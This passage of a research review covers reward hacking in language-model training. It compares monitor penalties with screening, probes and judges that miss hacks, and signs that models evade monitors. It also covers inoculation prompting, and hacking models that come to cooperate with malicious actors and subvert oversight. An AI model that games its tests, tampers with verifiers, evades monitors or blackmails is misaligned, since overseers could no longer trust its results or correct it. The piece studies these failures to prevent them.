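The researchers tried two ways of handling outputs that a monitor flagged. One was a penalty that subtracted 3 points, the same number a correct program earned. The other was screening, which left the flagged output out of the update, so training neither encouraged nor discouraged it.

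With a perfect monitor, penalties cut the hacking rate to about 0% and screening cut it to 0.9%. The monitor flagged only programs that failed the real tests, so a correct program that also replaced the tests kept its reward. Under screening, such programs became more common. Models trained with either method also ended up better at ordinary programming than models trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

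They then reversed some of the monitor's verdicts to lower its accuracy to 90% or 70%. Penalties still prevented more hacking than screening did, but harmed programming ability more. A mistaken penalty discourages the model from everything it did in an honest program, while mistaken screening only discards the program. At equal monitor accuracy, screening left programming scores about 2.3 points higher than penalties did (95% confidence interval 0.3–4.3).

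A monitor's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well it would prevent hacking. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was right only 80% of the time during training, yet no run that used it for penalties learned to hack, while one penalty run with the 90% accurate monitor did. A language model acting as judge was right only about half the time, but it caught roughly 85–95% of the hacks. Penalties based on its verdicts still gave some protection, but they considerably reduced programming ability. These results make sense if preventing hacking depends mainly on the share of hacks caught, while false alarms mainly damage the skill.

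The run that failed with the 90% accurate monitor shows how a penalty can be too small. Any program in the right format earned 0.5, and passing the tests added 3. A successful hack therefore earned 3.5 if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if the monitor caught it:

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

On a problem that the model couldn't solve, an honest attempt scored only 0.5, so training still favoured the hack. A penalty of 4 would have reduced the hack's average score to −0.1, but it would also have lowered the scores of honest programs further whenever the monitor wrongly flagged them.

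The researchers ran each design only three times, and most runs either had no hacking or ended with a hacking rate of 40–60%. With penalties from the 90% accurate monitor, for example, the hacking rate averaged 15%, as it would if one run ended at about 45% and two near zero. Such an average doesn't describe any of the runs, and small differences between designs could easily be luck.

### Why some evidence should stay out of training

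A penalty lowers the reward only for shortcuts that the monitor detects. Training can therefore teach a model either to stop taking the shortcut or to take it in a way the monitor doesn't detect.

The benchmark showed some signs of the second outcome. The judge was less accurate on long responses, and in one screening run the model's responses grew to over 1,000 tokens as hacking took over. In runs that ended in hacking, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to finish. These runs were too few to show that the models had learned to evade the monitors.

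Evasion may become harder to notice as models do more of their reasoning internally, because a monitor that reads only the written reasoning would have less evidence. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

One precaution is to keep a second test out of training and use it only to accept or reject the finished model. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which 10% of training methods produce an aligned AI, the rest produce a misaligned one, and the test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones would pass. A developer who keeps training new models until one passes therefore has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned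 one.

If the developer instead trains each model to pass the test, and a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to do so, nearly every model will pass. The chance that a passing model is aligned falls back towards 10%. Saving the test for the end means training more models, because only 18 in 100 pass. The developer has to train between five and six on average to get one that passes.

The advantage also depends on having some good methods to choose from. If 1% of methods work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned. One reader pointed out that the methods may succeed or fail together, in which case trying another helps little.

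The post concludes that training against such a detector is "doomed", which seems too strong as a general rule. In the benchmark, penalising whatever the probe flagged did stop the hacking, but the researchers could tell this only because they had separate tests that the probe didn't influence. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that some measures are better used in training and others are better kept out of training so that developers can use them to check the results.

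### Shortcuts that come back

A test also has to come late enough in training. Wu and Tang's models stopped rewriting their tests and later started again, so a developer who checked them in between, at step 20, might have thought the problem had gone away. All five runs of each model followed this pattern. Wu and Tang used the benchmark's environment, with Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B in place of Qwen.

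Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, also looked for an internal signal that would reveal the shortcut. They wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations. In one pair, the first sentence described closing support tickets without fixing anything because closures raise the score, and the second described fixing the problem. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of sentence to get a "shortcut direction". They built similar directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated.

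The shortcut direction followed the rise in hacking much more closely than the other two did. This suggests that the models represented rewriting the tests more as a shortcut than as a deception, though the evidence is only a correlation.

Wu and Tang then used the signal in training. They compared each output's shortcut score with the average for its group, and changed the reward of outputs that scored above average:

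$$r' = r\,\bigl(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\bigr) \quad \text{when } z > 0$$

Here r is the original reward, z is how many standard deviations the shortcut score lies above the average, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The function σ rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1.

Phi's hacking rate was 84.0% at strength α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2, and the arithmetic helps to explain the difference. With α = 1, a successful hack whose shortcut score is one standard deviation above average keeps about 27% of its 3.5 points, or 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 that an honest but failing program can earn. With α = 2, every output with an above-average shortcut score gets a negative reward.

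The table compares this method with blocking the shortcut direction while the model writes its outputs. Wu and Tang measured the hacking rate with the loophole open and programming ability with it closed:

| Model and training | Hacking rate | New LeetCode problems solved | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi, loophole open | 99.9% | 1.2% | 57.3% |
| Phi, direction blocked during writing | 72.3% | 6.1% | 60.9% |
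| Phi, reward changed | 24.9% | 12.0% | 65.2% |
| Phi, loophole closed | 2.5% | 15.2% | 68.2% |
| Llama, loophole open | 78.9% | 1.9% | 43.2% |
| Llama, direction blocked during writing | 53.4% | 3.0% | 44.5% |
| Llama, reward changed | 15.1% | 5.1% | 47.6% |
| Llama, loophole closed | 1.9% | 6.8% | 48.7% |

Changing the reward recovered most of the programming ability that the models lost when the loophole was open. Closing the loophole worked even better on every measure, so an internal signal is most useful for flaws that nobody has found. Wu and Tang tested the signal on only two small models and one kind of shortcut. They also didn't test whether a longer run would teach a model to hack without raising its shortcut score.

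### Permitting the shortcut during training

Inoculation prompting changes the instructions but not the reward. During training, developers instruct the model to take the shortcut or tell it that the shortcut is acceptable, and they remove that instruction afterward. A model that stores answers when told to is following instructions, so rewarding it is less likely to teach it to store answers when nobody has asked, or to disregard what people want in general.

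*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that learn by imitation. The researchers trained Qwen2-7B on solutions that all hard-coded the answer to a visible test, with an added instruction to write code that worked only on that test. They then removed the instruction and checked the model's new programs against the visible test and two hidden ones. The model hard-coded less often and wrote more correct programs than one trained on the same solutions without the instruction.

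The wording of the instruction can make a large difference. In another experiment, models learned to agree with users who were always right in training. Telling the model during training to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced its later habit of agreeing with wrong solutions, but telling it to "respond" that way worked much less well. Prompts that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally reduced it more afterwards.

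In reinforcement learning, there are two separate effects to measure: whether the model still takes the shortcut after the instruction is removed, and whether learning the shortcut makes it misbehave in other ways.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied the second effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, the Anthropic experiment whose wider misconduct Yudelson and Ivanov couldn't reproduce. Models that learned to hack coding tasks also began to cooperate with malicious actors and try to subvert oversight. Three measures reduced this misconduct: preventing the hacking (for example, with penalties), making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting. According to Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, inoculation was the most reliable of the three. The inoculated models still hacked, but their hacking didn't lead to wider misconduct.

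Jose and Stastny found the same effect when they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. Models trained with an inoculation prompt hacked nearly all the time, but scored about as well on tests of misconduct as models that had never learned to hack. Another group found no measurable benefit from inoculation on the models it tested.

They also tried giving the permission in advance, by training the model before reinforcement learning on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model's answers then approved of reward hacking, even when it was challenged. But once it learned to hack, it misbehaved more than hacking models that had never seen the documents, with misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model's answers about a shortcut may therefore be a poor guide to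 what it will learn from taking one.

Results on the first effect, whether the shortcut persists, also vary. In the December 2025 benchmark, inoculation gave only modest protection. After the instruction was removed, models rarely hacked in some runs and hacked almost constantly in others. The most protective prompt also harmed programming ability the most. In Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzles, by contrast, two models hacked almost every time during training but rarely after the researchers removed the prompt.

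Much of the difference may come from how specific the prompt is. Khalifa's prompt and the most protective prompt in the benchmark both described the exact trick. *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* compared general and specific prompts directly, using Llama 3.3 70B. Training with the best general request to hack left a hacking rate of about 50%, while training with a request to hard-code the test answers left about 0%. If the prompt tells the model how to hack, the model hacks from the start and has less to learn from the reward. But developers who can describe a shortcut this precisely can usually detect it or repair the check instead.

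In the same work, researchers tried an approach that doesn't name the trick in the training prompt. They taught the model that it had a mild desire for a high score, which it could satisfy by hacking during training. When they told it at test time that it would get full marks whatever it did, it hacked about 10% of the time. This result required a preliminary round of worked examples, which used the same kind of hack that the later training rewarded. Without those examples, the model hacked about 100% of the time.

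Developers can also tell the model how they will judge each output. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) does this with labels describing the evaluation, in the hope that the model will respond well when a label describes stricter oversight than it had in training. Unlike inoculation, which separates the shortcut from ordinary use, this method tries to teach the model how its behaviour should change with the quality of the evaluation. The evidence so far comes from two deliberately small experiments.

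These instructions limit what a model learns from a shortcut but don't teach the skill, so any improvement in skill has to come from something else in the training. After training with two of Wichers and colleagues' four prompts, Qwen wrote correct programs more often than before, probably because even the hard-coded examples taught it to follow instructions and write valid code. In the spillway experiments, every task had a faulty test that a correct program would fail, and the researchers point out that not training the model at all would have been the best option.

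### Changing the training material

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) show in *Teaching Claude Why* that training a model on examples like those in a test it failed can improve its score without fixing the underlying problem. They tested good conduct by putting Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

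They then trained it on different kinds of material:

| Training material | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar situations, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
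| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on situations like those in the test nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test but didn't reduce it on separate automated audits. Another model was trained on examples of giving advice, which were much less like the test because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it. That model matched the best test score with about one twenty-eighth as much training text and did best on the audits' overall measure of misbehaviour.

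Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught the reasons for good conduct as well as the right actions. Different material alone wasn't enough, as the misbehaviour rate was 19% when they left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles more closely.

They don't claim that this training would stop a model from learning to hack in environments that reward hacking. Their result still matters for choosing tests, because scores on a test that resembles the training material can improve for reasons that don't carry over elsewhere. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So the advice result is better read as an example of what can work than as evidence that developers have solved the problem.

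For practical skills, the equivalent is to train in varied environments and test in others, as Mehta and colleagues did with simulated office work.

### A design for the sorting task

These results suggest how to train a model to write sorting functions and how to test whether it has learned to do so. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

The verifier has to stop using the file of ten stored answers. Instead, after the model submits its function, the verifier generates new lists and runs the function on them where the model can't read or change anything. It checks that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input, because a function that always returned an empty list would pass a check for order alone.

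Testing a sorting function on more lists makes a shortcut less likely to pass. Suppose a function sorts only lists of up to 20 items, and one in ten test lists is longer. It passes all the tests 35% of the time with ten lists, but only 0.5% of the time with 50. If attempts at a complete sort succeed 10% of the time, the verifier must use at least 22 lists for those attempts to score higher on average than the shortcut (0.9^22 ≈ 0.098). Including several long lists every time would catch the shortcut with fewer lists, but only someone who had thought of that gap would do it.

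A penalty for tampering with the verifier must be large enough that tampering earns less on average than an honest failure. Suppose a pass earns 1, a fail earns 0, tampering always produces a pass, and a monitor catches 90% of attempts. If the model loses 1 point each time it is caught, tampering still earns 0.1 on average. On a task the model can't do honestly, that is more than the 0 it would otherwise get, so the penalty has to be more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Training should also begin with tasks that the model solves about half the time, so that honest work earns reward from the start.

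Most prompts should just ask for a working function. Developers should drop any task with a flaw they can't repair, or say in its prompt that the shortcut is allowed. Success on a task that allows the shortcut wouldn't count as evidence of skill.

**What to train on.** The model practises sorting numbers, words and dates, in either direction, with varied wording and list lengths.

Developers keep some whole kinds of task out of training, such as sorting records by two fields, using an invented alphabet, or repairing a faulty sort inside a larger program. They also hold back a set of tasks in which the model can reach a file of answers. A second monitor, which could be people reading a random sample of programs, does not affect the reward.

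Developers would run this design at least five times, because single runs can be so misleading. They would compare it with five runs that use the original test file, five that give rewards at random, and the base model with worked examples and many attempts per task. The results on the held-back tasks would then support different conclusions:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Success rises on practised kinds of task but not on held-back kinds | The model learned a skill that covers part of the range |
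| Success rises just as much with random rewards | The reward for correct sorting didn't cause the improvement |
| The model sorts well but copies when the answers are within reach | It has the skill but still prefers the shortcut |
| The model sorts well only when it expects a grade | It has the skill but uses it for the grader |
| Success rises on held-back kinds in nearly every run, whether or not answers are within reach or the model expects a grade | The model has the skill and uses it generally |

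Only the last result would count as success for the whole design. In the copying test, if the model never copied in 300 attempts, developers could be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Developers could vary whether the model expects a grade by using Højmark and colleagues' method of changing its beliefs, since a model might not believe a prompt that says nobody will check.

If the base model already solved the held-back tasks occasionally, training may only have made an existing skill more reliable.

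If the model scores too low on the held-back tasks and the developers change the training in response, they need new ones for the next attempt, because the old ones have influenced the design.
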